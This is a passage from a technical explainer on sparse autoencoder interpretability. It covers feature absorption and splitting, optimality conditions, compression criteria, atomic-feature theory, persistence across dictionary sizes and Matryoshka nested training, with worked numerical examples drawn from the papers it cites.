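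They also tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for a word's true first letter and switching on the latent for another letter. In the best SAEs this worked well on average, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, since switching off the main S latent does nothing to a word whose S direction is part of another latent. The edits also worked better with about 16,000 latents than with about 65,000, so a bigger dictionary can be worse for controlling a general property.

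Spelling is a narrow test, though. First letters are unusual because many individual words have their own latents, any of which could absorb part of the general latent's role. The absorption rate for subjects, languages or styles could be quite different.

### Why a strict parent and child cannot both be optimal

Chanin and colleagues compare the faithful dictionary with one family of alternatives. Dorrell derives a more general condition that the latents of any optimal dictionary must satisfy. The analysis covers the L1 objective and leaves out the encoder, so each latent can take any nonnegative activation on each input. Its results therefore come from the objective and not from the limitations of a particular encoder.

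For a given latent i, each input on which i is off defines a point. The point has one coordinate for every other latent j, equal to j's activation on that input divided by j's average activation. In an optimal dictionary, some weighted average of these points must have coordinates 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the decoder directions of i and j. Equivalently, the point with those coordinates must lie in the convex hull of the input points.

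For two latents that are sometimes off together, the condition is simple. If i is the chosen latent and j is the other one,

1 − cos θ ≤ (largest activation of j while i is off) / (average activation of j)

In the faithful dictionary, let the punctuation latent be i and the comma latent be j. Their directions are at right angles, so the left side of the condition is 1. The comma latent fires only when the punctuation latent does, so the right side is 0 and the condition fails. It would also fail at any other angle, unless the two directions were identical. *An optimal dictionary can therefore never contain both a strict parent and its child*, however the network arranges their directions.

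The absorbed dictionary passes easily. The left side is now 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. While the punctuation latent is off, the comma latent fires at 50 times its average activation, so the right side is 50.

The condition arises because activations cannot be negative. If we move a little of the parent's direction into the child latent, the parent's activation has to fall by a matching amount wherever the child fires. This reduces the L1 penalty in proportion to the amount we move, while the increase from the child's longer direction grows only with the square of that amount, so a small enough move always lowers the total penalty. But the move is possible only if the parent fires wherever the child does. With two independent features, one often fires while the other is off, and the same move would require a negative activation there, so SAEs can recover independent features but not nested ones.

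Mutually exclusive latents can satisfy the condition. Dorrell shows that a set of them is stable if their directions are at right angles and some inputs belong to none of the categories. Splitting and absorption both turn a hierarchy into such a set. Splitting replaces "punctuation mark" with one latent for each kind. Absorption leaves a latent for "punctuation mark other than a comma", which is another category alongside the comma. A general latent that survives in a large dictionary may therefore have become a leftover category, so to pass the persistence test it must still fire on the cases that belong to its children, as well as have the right label.

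It also means that the lack of strict parent-child pairs in an ordinary dictionary is not evidence against hierarchy in the network, because an optimal dictionary would lack them whether or not the network had a hierarchy.

Dorrell tested the condition on a publicly available SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small using web text. About 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5% of tokens, which gives roughly 14 million ordered pairs. No pair violated the condition, even when lowering the cutoff to 0.2% raised the number of pairs to 77 million.

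To show that violations were possible, Dorrell applied the same SAE to activations from layers it was not trained on. There were no violations at layers 7 and 9, but 22 at layer 6, 146 at layer 4 and 3 at layer 10. All were strict hierarchies, in which one latent fired only where another did. Most of the layer 6 violations came from a single latent. At layer 8 it fired on 6–38% of tokens in the first 40 positions of a text, but at layer 6 it fired on all of them. Every other latent that fired only near the beginning of a text therefore became its child.

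Unfamiliar text had a similar effect. English Wikipedia produced no violations, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. One latent responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé", and fires almost everywhere on French text. Latents for ordinary grammar then fire only where it does, although on English text they almost always fire without it. These pairs in French text show only that the dictionary does not suit the data, though they could be mistaken for a hierarchy of concepts.

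The result on familiar text is weaker than the number of pairs suggests. The right side of the inequality depends on the child's *largest* activation while the parent is off, so a single stray token can let a pair pass. Passing also doesn't rule out partial absorption. In the toy pair that appeared together 95% of the time, the child sometimes fires alone, so the pair could pass in its faithful form, but the trained SAE still partly absorbed the parent. The GPT-2 test does show that strict nesting is absent among the commonly active latents, as an optimal dictionary requires.

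### When is a split worth its cost?

Splitting always looks worthwhile when judged by L0 alone, and Dorrell shows that the L1 objective also favours ever finer splits as the dictionary grows. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) propose counting bits instead. They treat the SAE as a way of sending activation vectors, and look for the dictionary that gives the shortest message at a given accuracy.

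For each active latent, the message has to say which latent it is and how strongly it fires. With D latents in the dictionary and B bits for each activation, this takes at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D)

bits per token. A GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per activation needs 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 original activations at the same precision would take 5,376 bits, although that comparison flatters the SAE, which loses some of the information. A larger dictionary costs more for each active latent because there are more latents to choose from, so a lower L0 does not automatically make the message shorter.

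For a single split, suppose a dictionary describes two properties, A and B, that are present with probabilities p(A) and p(B). One option is to have one latent for each. The other is to have three latents that never fire together, for "A only", "B only" and "both". As with the blue square, the three-latent version has a lower L0 if A and B ever occur together. To compare message lengths, let H(p) be the average number of bits needed to say whether something with probability p has happened:

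H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Encoding with two latents takes H(p(A)) + H(p(B)), and encoding with three takes the sum of H over the probabilities of "A only", "B only" and "both". The split is worth making if the three-latent sum is smaller.

Suppose each property is present on 10% of tokens. If the two are independent, they occur together on 1% of tokens. Encoding them then takes 0.938 bits per token with two latents and 0.954 with three, so splitting makes the message longer even though it lowers L0. If they occur together on 5% of tokens, two latents still take 0.938 bits but three take only 0.859, so splitting makes the message shorter. By this criterion, a separate latent for "blue square" is justified only if blue things are square much more often than chance would predict.

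The same formula does not preserve a parent latent in an ordinary dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that it helps to use a different code, which includes information about the child only when the parent is present. If a token is not punctuation, the message can omit that it is not a comma. The bits needed for the punctuation example are as follows, counting only which latents fire, not how strongly.

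| Code | L0 | Mean L1 | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, each latent sent separately | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.610 |
| Absorbed | 0.10 | 0.108 | 0.544 |
| Faithful, child sent only if parent is present | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.541 |

When the message lists each latent separately, the absorbed dictionary does better than the faithful one on all three measures. The tree-shaped code restores the parent and gives the shortest message of the three, by a small margin. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that its message is always shorter than the absorbed code's. With frequencies like these, the main benefit is that keeping the parent no longer makes the message longer. Nested dictionaries instead try to preserve general latents by changing the training objective so that the early latents have to reconstruct the input without the later ones.

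The criterion gave sensible results when Ayonrinde and colleagues tested it on SAEs trained on handwritten digits. They compared SAEs of different sizes that had the same reconstruction error. The widest and sparsest dictionaries had latents that resembled whole digits, and the narrowest had small fragments. Dictionaries in between gave the shortest messages, and their latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. They used message length to choose among finished SAEs, not to train them. The criterion measures how economical a description is, so we can use it to identify a wasteful split, but not to determine whether the network itself makes the distinction.

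### Do trained dictionaries reach the optimum?

The loss and convex-hull arguments describe dictionaries that reach the minimum of their loss, but training might stop somewhere else. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested this on artificial data with known features, following a protocol from a research agenda by Lionel Levine. Plascencia reports that the agenda contains a proof for the case of two nested features and no encoder to limit the code. In that case the best dictionary is the absorbed solution, which has one latent for the parent and one along the sum of parent and child.

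The data had 256 features with random directions in a 64-dimensional space, grouped into 128 possible parent-child pairs. Plascencia varied the share of pairs that were nested, from none to all. Each ordinary feature was present in one input in 32, and a nested child in one in 1,024. The main experiment covered ten combinations of nesting, penalty strength and dictionary size, with 20 random starts each, for 200 fits in total. A fit counted as a full recovery if every feature had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. A latent counted as a merge if it was close to a weighted sum of two features but not close to either alone.

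The fits produced no full recoveries and no merges. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but their codes were about 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones, and for a typical feature the most similar latent had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7. Plascencia calls this the diffuse phase. In 44 of the 200 fits, at least one feature had a matching latent, though only 0.42% of all possible matches occurred. The paper's conclusion that no latent is close to any true feature is therefore slightly too strong.

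Longer training didn't help. Doubling the number of updates for one combination moved the median cosine similarity from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia then repeated the experiment with small random batches, the usual training method, and again found no recoveries or merges in 3,300 further fits covering all 165 combinations in the protocol. A larger dictionary helped a little. In the one direct comparison, going from 256 to 512 latents raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%.

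These results show that a dictionary can reconstruct its inputs almost perfectly while capturing almost none of the true features, and that a theorem about the best dictionary may not describe the one that training finds. But they are not strong evidence against absorption. A dictionary has to separate a parent from unrelated features before it can absorb the parent into a child, and the SAEs failed just as completely when no features were nested, so something other than hierarchy made this data too hard for them. With no nesting, an average input had about eight features present, all sharing 64 dimensions with 248 others. The toy data of Chanin and colleagues had 0.4 features on an average input and enough dimensions for all of its features to be at right angles.

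The incentive to absorb was also small, because the saving is proportional to how often the child appears. The child appeared in less than 0.1% of inputs here, compared with 5% in the toy data of Chanin and colleagues. Making a pair nested also made its child 32 times rarer, so rarity could explain even the slight decline in alignment at high levels of nesting. Plascencia lists a version with matched frequencies as a next step. The study also used only one draw of feature directions and the basic SAE with an L1 penalty, without the later modifications that many researchers now use.

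It is still unclear why these SAEs missed the true features. The encoder may be too simple to detect so many overlapping features, or the cause may be the training path, the finite data or the number of features. Gemma Scope's dictionaries do not look this diffuse, at least for spelling, where most letters had one or two latents that were clearly more similar to the probe than the others. For those latents, the gaps that Chanin and colleagues found are more informative than Plascencia's null result.

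## Does splitting end at a fixed set of features?

An ordinary dictionary tends to split a general latent into specific ones once it has room for them, because this lowers its loss. If splitting stopped, the remaining latents would be good candidates for *atoms*, features that do not split further in a larger dictionary. Atoms would pass the persistence test by definition, since a latent for one would reappear at every larger size. One theoretical result implies that splitting can continue until every data point has its own latent. Another implies that larger dictionaries recover more of a fixed list of atoms. The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about sparsity and which dictionaries to consider.

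### One latent for every data point

As the "blue square" example showed, one latent that points in the same direction as an activation vector needs less total activation to reconstruct it than two latents combined. Dorrell shows that if the number of latents is unlimited, giving every data point its own latent is therefore an optimal solution under the L1 penalty.

A dictionary can sometimes reach the same loss with far fewer latents. Data points on one ray, meaning in the same direction from the decoder's bias vector, can share a latent that fires more strongly for the more distant points. Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on two-dimensional data in the shape of a cross, and only four latents ever fired, one for each arm. The bias had moved to the centre of the cross, as the theory predicts. (When the penalty is very small, the best bias is the geometric median, the point with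 the smallest total distance to the data.)

The penalty also reduces the number of latents needed. Dorrell uses a penalty of 2λ per unit of activation, so the loss is lowest when a latent's reconstruction stops a distance λ short of its data point. If λ is 0.5 and a point lies 3 units from the bias, its own latent should have an activation of 2.5. A point less than 0.5 from the bias should not activate any latent. Once a locally optimal dictionary leaves no residual longer than λ, adding latents cannot lower its loss. A stronger penalty can therefore stop the splitting earlier, but it leaves more of the data unexplained.

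A network can have many more rays than features, though. Suppose it has only two features, "blue" and "square", at right angles and with strengths that vary independently. Each ratio of the two strengths is then a separate ray. With one latent per feature, an input with blue at 1 and square at 0.5 needs 1.5 units of total activation. Adding a latent midway between the two lowers the total to 1.21, and a latent aimed exactly at the input lowers it to 1.12. Further latents reduce the total by less and less, but an L1 dictionary can keep lowering its penalty until it has covered every ratio in the data. So even a network with two features could produce endless splitting under an L1 penalty.

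Practical dictionaries are far from this limit. The largest one that Bricken and colleagues trained had about 61,000 training vectors for each latent. We can use the wide limit to see which direction the L1 objective favors, but not to predict how much splitting will occur in a real dictionary.

### Features that form curves

Endless splitting could also come from how the network represents properties that vary continuously, such as hue or the time of year. It might represent one as a curve or surface instead of a single direction. Researchers call these shapes feature manifolds. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) is one study of them.

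The simplest case is a circle of radius 1, with each time of year at its own angle. Suppose the dictionary has latents spaced evenly around the circle and only one may fire at a time. The average squared error is 0.18 with four latents, 0.05 with eight and 0.013 with 16. Each doubling cuts the error to roughly a quarter, but the error never reaches zero. A latent for summer could split into latents for months, then weeks, then days, with no natural last step.

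The result changes if two latents can fire together. Four latents at right angles can then reproduce every point on the circle exactly, because each point is a positive combination of its two nearest latents. More latents would not improve the reconstruction, but they would still lower an L1 penalty, since the four-latent code uses 1.27 units of activation on average, while a latent aimed exactly at the point uses 1.

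Refining a curve also competes with learning rare features, which affects how SAEs scale, a question Michaud and colleagues (2025) study. Suppose the circle is present on 10% of inputs and one latent at a time describes it. Going from eight latents to 16 lowers the average error by 0.0037, or 0.00046 per added latent. A latent for a separate feature of strength 1 that appears on one input in 10,000 would lower the error by only 0.0001, so it is better to refine the circle first. Going from 16 latents to 32 lowers the error by only 0.00006 per added latent, so at that point the rare feature is the better use of a latent. A large dictionary could therefore contain both fine divisions of common curves and latents that never split, and we could not infer from its size alone how many features it had found.

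### The case for atoms

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that there is a fixed list of M atoms and that a model represents each text as a sum of at most K of them. From this they derive the *recovery principle*: a dictionary with fewer than M latents recovers the most common atoms, and a larger one recovers the same atoms plus some rarer ones.

They explain the idea by comparing a dictionary to a small vocabulary. Someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk might save effort by using one word for both, but would then need a second word to cancel the sidewalk when mentioning a tree alone. Separate words work better as long as each thing sometimes appears without the other.

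To state the principle more precisely, let p be the share of inputs on which an atom is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. A dictionary of m latents recovers the atom if

p ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. Recovery means that some latent points in nearly the atom's direction and fires on nearly the same inputs. The guarantee is weak in numerical terms. If the i-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the number of atoms it covers grows only with √m, so a dictionary 100 times larger has only 10 times as many guaranteed atoms. In simulations, trained SAEs recovered a much larger share.

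The proof needs several assumptions:

- The dictionary may activate as many latents per input as there are active atoms, so k = K.
- Exactly K atoms are active on every input, and their strengths vary, with no combination of strengths too rare or too common.
- For any two atoms, each appears without the other in at least a fixed share of its occurrences.
- Training gets within a constant factor of the lowest possible error.
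- In both the true dictionary and the learned one, no set of up to 2K directions is close to linearly dependent, which means that no direction in the set is nearly a weighted sum of the others.

The last assumption rules out the most extreme splitting. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so if K is at least 2, the theorem does not cover dictionaries with three or more latents in one plane, such as the four latents of Dorrell's cross or any fine tiling of a circle. Ordinary SAE training does not enforce this restriction. The theorem shows that a good dictionary recovers common atoms if its latents are well separated, but not that training will produce such a dictionary rather than a finer tiling.

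In reply to the argument from curves, Peng and colleagues say that a set of separate atoms can produce a curve if their activations overlap in the right way. For the 366 dates of the year, written as month and day, they found 12 month-related latents in a dictionary of 131,072. The activations of these 12 latents, without their decoder directions, were enough to reproduce the curved arrangement of the dates. Eight colour latents did the same for colours. But Peng and colleagues chose these latents by exploratory inspection, and we would also expect 12 overlapping month latents if the dictionary had tiled a continuous circle. A better test would be whether a much larger dictionary still has 12 month latents or has split them into weeks.

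A parent feature and its child violate the third assumption because the child never appears without the parent. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem for families with one parent and two children, in which exactly one child accompanies the parent each time. If the family is common enough, the dictionary has a separate latent for each of the three features, with the same firing pattern as that feature. The latents' directions are less certain, because a child latent may subtract some of the parent's direction while the parent latent fires more strongly to compensate.

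This is compatible with Dorrell's convex-hull condition, which rules out a strict parent and child in the same optimal dictionary, because the two theories limit activity differently. Dorrell's theory penalizes every unit of activation, so silencing the parent lowers the penalty. The theory of Peng and colleagues allows up to K active latents and gives no benefit for using fewer. When feature strengths vary, using both latents can then reduce the error. If "punctuation mark" has strength 1 and "comma" has strength 0.5, a single latent midway between their directions leaves a squared error of 0.125, while two separate latents leave none.

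### What larger dictionaries keep

Peng and colleagues tested their theory on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which each turn a whole text into one vector. For each model they trained TopK dictionaries of nine sizes, doubling from 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 90 million embeddings. They counted a latent as persistent if every larger dictionary had a partner for it with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two latents in the same dictionary could not share a partner.

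In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 72.6% of Gemini latents and 69.4% of Nemotron latents persisted, meaning they had partners at all five larger sizes. The number of persistent Gemini latents rose from 303 in the smallest dictionary to 2,974 at 4,096 latents and 15,881 at 32,768. The 72.6% figure is high, given that two Gemini dictionaries of 4,096 latents that differed only in their random seed matched on 87% of latents.

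However, a cosine similarity of 0.7 is a lenient standard here, because a punctuation latent could narrowly pass by matching a comma latent that had absorbed it. Comparing activations is stricter, since an on-off child latent has to cover about half of its parent's firings to reach a correlation of 0.7. By that measure, 59.7% of the Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron latents persisted at size 4,096. Most of the persistence is therefore real, which contradicts the simple picture that every latent becomes narrower as the dictionary grows.

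K-means, which sorts texts into a chosen number of clusters, illustrates that simple picture. Each text belongs to exactly one cluster, so adding clusters makes them smaller, and a general cluster cannot remain alongside its parts. Larger SAEs instead had about as many common latents as smaller ones, plus a longer tail of rare latents. Peng and colleagues treat this comparison as descriptive because the methods partly determine the result. With m clusters, the average cluster must contain 1/m of the texts, and the number of latents that may fire also limits how common an SAE's latents can be on average.

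More common latents were also more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts. In dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one roughly 80% to 92% of the time. The relationship was weaker in the smallest dictionaries. But common latents may be easier to reproduce simply because they have more training data, whether or not they are atoms.

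To test whether the training data mattered, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five mixtures of datasets, including one with only datasets built from Wikipedia and one with none of those. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across any two mixtures. They compared this with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of the PCA directions matched, with a median of 1%. The SAE directions are more stable, but PCA is an easy baseline to beat because a small change in the data can rotate several of its directions when they explain similar amounts of variance. K-means centres from the different mixtures would have been a harder comparison. The dictionaries are therefore only partly robust, since 41% to 74% of their latents depended on the training data or on chance.

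Peng and colleagues used labelled hierarchies of words, cities and species to test whether a parent latent and its children can coexist, since the persistence of individual latents does not show this. For each category, they chose the latent and firing threshold that detected it best in half of the data, then calculated the F1 score on the other half. The average score was highest in dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every level, including first letters, two-letter prefixes, and each rank from kingdom to genus. So the largest dictionaries did not gain specific categories at the expense of general ones.

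The results for cities are weaker evidence that the two levels coexist in one description, because the general and specific latents responded to different texts. No dictionary had a latent that reliably detected a city's continent from the name alone, so the researchers had to embed a question asking which continent the city was in. They used a different question for its country.

They also searched the largest Gemini dictionary for parent-child pairs by firing pattern and found 114,762. One chain runs from music to jazz to John Coltrane, and another from food to potatoes to hash browns. In each pair, the parent had to fire on at least about 70% of the child's firings. That is much stricter than the 16% coverage that Bricken and colleagues' threshold implied, but the parent can still miss almost a third of the child's firings.

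### A parent latent that disappears and returns

According to the theory, a general latent lost to splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough. Peng and colleagues call this mesoscale splitting because the general latent is missing only at middle dictionary sizes. Their example is a family of three atoms, "pet", "cat" and "dog", where every pet is either a cat or a dog.

With one latent for the family, the best direction is mostly "pet" with a little of "cat" and "dog", so the latent fires on every pet. With two latents, the dictionary learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no single latent fires on every pet. With three latents, it can learn the atoms "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately, so one latent again fires on every pet.

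Besides a third latent, the last step requires that the atoms' strengths vary and that two latents can be active for each pet. If all the atoms have strength 1, the two mixed latents already reconstruct every cat and dog perfectly with only one active at a time, so a third would not reduce the error. If k allows only one active latent per pet, "pet" and "cat" cannot fire together, however large the dictionary is.

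Words beginning with "a" followed this pattern in the Gemini dictionaries. At each size, Peng and colleagues found the latent that best detected such words and measured how often it fired on words with particular first two letters:

| Dictionary size | k | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

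The smallest dictionary had a good general latent for words beginning with "a". At 2,048 latents, separate latents fired in its place on most words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as". Their directions contained part of the general "a" direction, which resembles the absorption that Chanin and colleagues found in Gemma. At 131,072 latents, the general latent fired on nearly all the "a" words again, and the specific latents fired alongside it on about 75% to 87% of their words.

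The general latent's return is hard to attribute to dictionary size, because k had also increased by then. Peng and colleagues used k = 32 up to 4,096 latents, k = 64 up to 32,768, and k = 128 for the two largest dictionaries. The latent disappeared while k was still 32, so the larger size was enough to cause that split.

They then trained smaller dictionaries with k = 128, and the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents. This is good evidence that a general latent can survive in a moderately sized dictionary if enough latents are allowed to fire. It doesn't show that size alone brings a lost latent back, because they did not include the opposite control, a very large dictionary with k still at 32.

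### How many latents should be active?

If k affects whether a parent survives, researchers need a way to choose it. According to Peng and colleagues, *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a wrongly chosen k makes the latents' directions correlated, and suggests choosing the k that makes them closest to perpendicular.

The pet example shows why this could work. The mixed directions "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog" have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because they share the pet direction. If the atoms are at right angles, separating them lowers the similarity to zero. Peng and colleagues found a similar change among the Gemini latents for "a" and its two-letter prefixes, whose median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 in the dictionary of 32,768 latents to 0.008 in the largest one. However, k also doubled, from 64 to 128. Perpendicular directions could also be the wrong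 goal if the network gives related features similar directions.

Allowing more active latents does not improve everything. Peng and colleagues retrained three of the smaller dictionaries for each model with k = 128 and compared them with the same larger dictionaries as before. The table gives the share of latents that persisted, by decoder direction:

| Model | Dictionary size | Original k | Persistent, original k | Persistent, k = 128 |
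|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 512 | 32 | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| Gemini | 4,096 | 32 | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| Gemini | 32,768 | 64 | 48.5% | 39.3% |
| Nemotron | 512 | 32 | 50.6% | 41.0% |
| Nemotron | 4,096 | 32 | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| Nemotron | 32,768 | 64 | 38.9% | 41.5% |

Persistence fell in five of the six cases, so the setting that preserved the general "a" latent made the dictionaries as a whole less like their larger counterparts. This may be because a small dictionary has too few latents to give every active feature its own, so with a large k some of the active latents represent mixtures of features. Persistence therefore depends on k as well as dictionary size. It is about 70% under a particular schedule for increasing k, but about 60% when k is held at 128 in the smaller dictionaries.

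In simulated data, where the right k is known, the results were much cleaner. Peng and colleagues generated inputs with exactly eight active atoms out of 4,096 in a 512-dimensional space. With k = 8, an average of 94% to 96% of latents at each size had a match in every larger dictionary, judged by activations and at a stricter threshold of 0.8. When k was far too small, matches between activations declined more than matches between directions, so a stable direction does not guarantee a stable firing pattern. Plascencia's SAEs recovered almost none of the atoms, but they used an L1 penalty and their inputs had far fewer dimensions. Atoms known to exist can therefore be recoverable in one setting and not in another.

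These simulations may differ from the embedding results because the real k is unknown and probably varies from text to text, because some features are curves, or because there is no fixed set of atoms. Peng and colleagues favour the explanation that existing dictionaries are too small or too sparse. They predict that the Golden Gate Bridge latent and its neighbours in Claude 3 Sonnet share a San Francisco component, which a larger dictionary with a weaker sparsity penalty would separate. Nobody has yet confirmed this for Claude.

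These experiments, like the study of abstracts by O'Neill and colleagues, used embeddings of whole texts. Peng and colleagues name a language model's internal activations as a natural next test. The closest comparison is the GPT-2 study by Leask and colleagues, in which L0 hardly changed with dictionary size. If GPT-2 has many more active features than that L0 allowed, the atomic theory would predict the splitting they saw.

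### The coastline test

The measured length of a natural coastline grows as the ruler gets shorter, possibly without limit. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) asked whether the number of features counted likewise keeps growing as dictionaries get larger. They used a network with 64 hidden neurons trained on three parity tasks. In each task, the network had to determine whether an odd number of four bits were 1. The known tasks limit how many meaningful features the network could have. The dictionaries ranged from 32 to 1,024 latents.

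They counted *effective features*, not latents. If pᵢ is latent i's share of all the activation in the dictionary, the count is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Two latents with equal shares give F = 2. If one splits in half, F rises to 2.83, not 3, because the new latents have smaller shares than the unsplit one.

With an L1 strength of 0.1 or more, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew, although a strength of 10 suppressed the features altogether. This fits Dorrell's analysis, in which a stronger penalty reduces the number of latents an optimal dictionary needs. Bereska and colleagues interpret the plateau as a sign that they were measuring the network's own structure.

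The plateau is weaker evidence for atoms than that interpretation suggests. F gives little weight to rare latents, so a general latent could split off many rare special cases without raising F much. In one layer of the small language model Pythia-70M, 21,000 latents were active but F was only 5,600. F also doesn't measure whether the latents at one size match those at the next, which the persistence test requires. Bereska and colleagues warn that changing the SAE's settings shifts all the counts, so they recommend comparing networks only under identical settings. With an L1 strength of 0.01, the count for the parity network kept rising through every dictionary size they tried.

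## How do nested dictionaries produce an order from general to specific?

In a flat dictionary, absorption makes the code sparser without hurting the reconstruction. Nested training penalizes absorption because each of several initial groups of latents, called prefixes, must reconstruct the input by itself. If the punctuation latent stops firing on commas, the prefixes that include it but not the comma latent reconstruct those inputs less accurately.

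Noa Nabeshima published this method in December 2024. Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda, who had developed it independently, published their version about a week later. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues then tested it on artificial data and two language models in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML.

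The idea comes from Matryoshka representation learning, a method by Kusupati and colleagues for training embeddings whose first coordinates also work as a smaller embedding. Users can then shorten the vector when they have little computing power. In an SAE, the short reconstructions are used to influence what the latents learn, and researchers usually still use the whole dictionary after training.

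### The training procedure

Each training step has five parts:

1. Choose prefix sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, where mₙ is the full dictionary size.
2. Encode the activation vector x once, which gives one list of latent activations z.
3. Reconstruct x from each prefix, using only its latents and the decoder bias.
4. Add up the squared errors of all n reconstructions.
5. Adjust the weights to make this sum smaller.

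If dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i and c is the decoder bias, the reconstruction from the first m latents is

x̂ₘ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

and the loss is

loss = ‖x − x̂ₘ₁‖² + ‖x − x̂ₘ₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₘₙ‖² + αL_aux

The last term is an auxiliary loss from Gao and colleagues that helps prevent dead latents. Some versions also add an L1 penalty. When the only prefix is the full dictionary, the loss is that of an ordinary SAE.

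Because the encoder runs only once, a latent has the same activation in every reconstruction that includes it. The punctuation latent can't fire on commas for the short prefix and stay inactive for the full dictionary. Encoding once also saves computation. The program starts from the bias, adds the contribution of the first block of latents, records the error, and repeats this for each remaining block. A latent in the first block affects all n errors, while a latent in the last block affects only the final one.

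Researchers can fix the prefix sizes in advance or sample new ones for each batch. For Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues fixed them at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. This divides the dictionary into five blocks, and the loss does not order the latents within a block. For artificial data, they sampled ten prefixes per batch from a distribution that favours short ones, always including the full dictionary. Over many batches, some prefix will end between almost any two latents, so the order is more gradual. In a test on Gemma with about 16,000 latents, random prefixes did about as well as fixed ones, though slightly worse on two tests. Random sizes can also complicate training across several GPUs, so they chose fixed prefixes for the main experiment.

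The dictionaries trained on Gemma used BatchTopK to control sparsity. It keeps the B × K largest activations in a batch of B tokens, chosen across the latents from all the blocks. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, so whether a latent fires no longer depends on the other tokens or latents. A researcher can then use any prefix as a smaller dictionary without retraining.

### Why absorption stops paying

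In the punctuation example, 10% of tokens are punctuation marks and 2% are commas. The two features have perpendicular directions, a and b, and each has strength 1. Suppose the dictionary has two latents and two prefixes, where the first prefix contains one latent and the second contains both.

A first latent along a leaves the comma direction unexplained on 2% of tokens, for an average squared error of 0.02. A first latent along b would leave the punctuation direction unexplained on 10% of tokens, for an error of 0.10. The general feature therefore belongs in the first position. (A direction tilted slightly from a towards b would do better still, which is a form of feature hedging.)

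Suppose the comma latent absorbs the punctuation direction and the punctuation latent stops firing on commas. The full dictionary still reconstructs every input perfectly, but the first prefix has no active latent on a comma. It therefore reconstructs none of the vector a + b, whose squared length is 2, and its average error rises from 0.02 to 0.04. The average L1 penalty falls by about 0.012λ, from 0.12λ to about 0.108λ.

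| Dictionary | Error, first prefix | Error, full dictionary | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.02 | 0 | 0.12λ |
| Absorbed | 0.04 | 0 | 0.108λ |

The absorbed dictionary has the lower total only if 0.012λ is more than 0.02, which requires λ above about 1.7. In a flat dictionary, a penalty that strong would shrink an activation of 1 to about 0.15, which is too much for practical training. If the penalty applies separately to each prefix, as in the artificial-data experiment, absorption also reduces the first prefix's penalty by 0.02λ, and the threshold falls to about 0.63. A penalty of that strength would still shrink an activation of 1 by almost a third. These thresholds ignore shrinkage, but including it would make full absorption even less favorable here.

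Absorption adds 0.02 to the error for each prefix that contains the parent but not the child. If there are five prefixes, with the parent in the first block and the child in the last, it adds 0.08. But if both latents are in the same block of a fixed design, no prefix separates them, so there is no added error to discourage absorption.

The nested loss does not remove absorption completely. If a fraction δ of the punctuation direction moves into the comma latent, the first prefix's error rises by 0.02δ², while the L1 penalty falls by about 0.02λδ for small δ. A small enough δ therefore always lowers the total loss. With λ = 0.1 and the penalty applied once, the best δ is about 0.05, and the punctuation latent still fires at about 95% of full strength on commas. In a flat dictionary, δ would go to 1. Dorrell's proof that an optimal dictionary cannot contain a strict parent and its child applies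 to the flat objective, and in this example the nested objective keeps the pair almost intact.

The loss rewards latents for reducing error, which usually favors general features because a parent is always at least as common as its child. But a strong enough child can come before its parent. If "comma" had strength 3 instead of 1, a first latent along the comma direction would reduce the error by 0.18, compared with 0.10 for one along the punctuation direction.

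### The synthetic tree and the TinyStories model

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on data with a known hierarchy. They arranged features in a tree, gave each one its own direction in a 20-dimensional space, and let a child feature appear only when its parent did. They then trained a flat and a nested SAE, each with 20 latents, for 40,000 steps with 200 inputs each.

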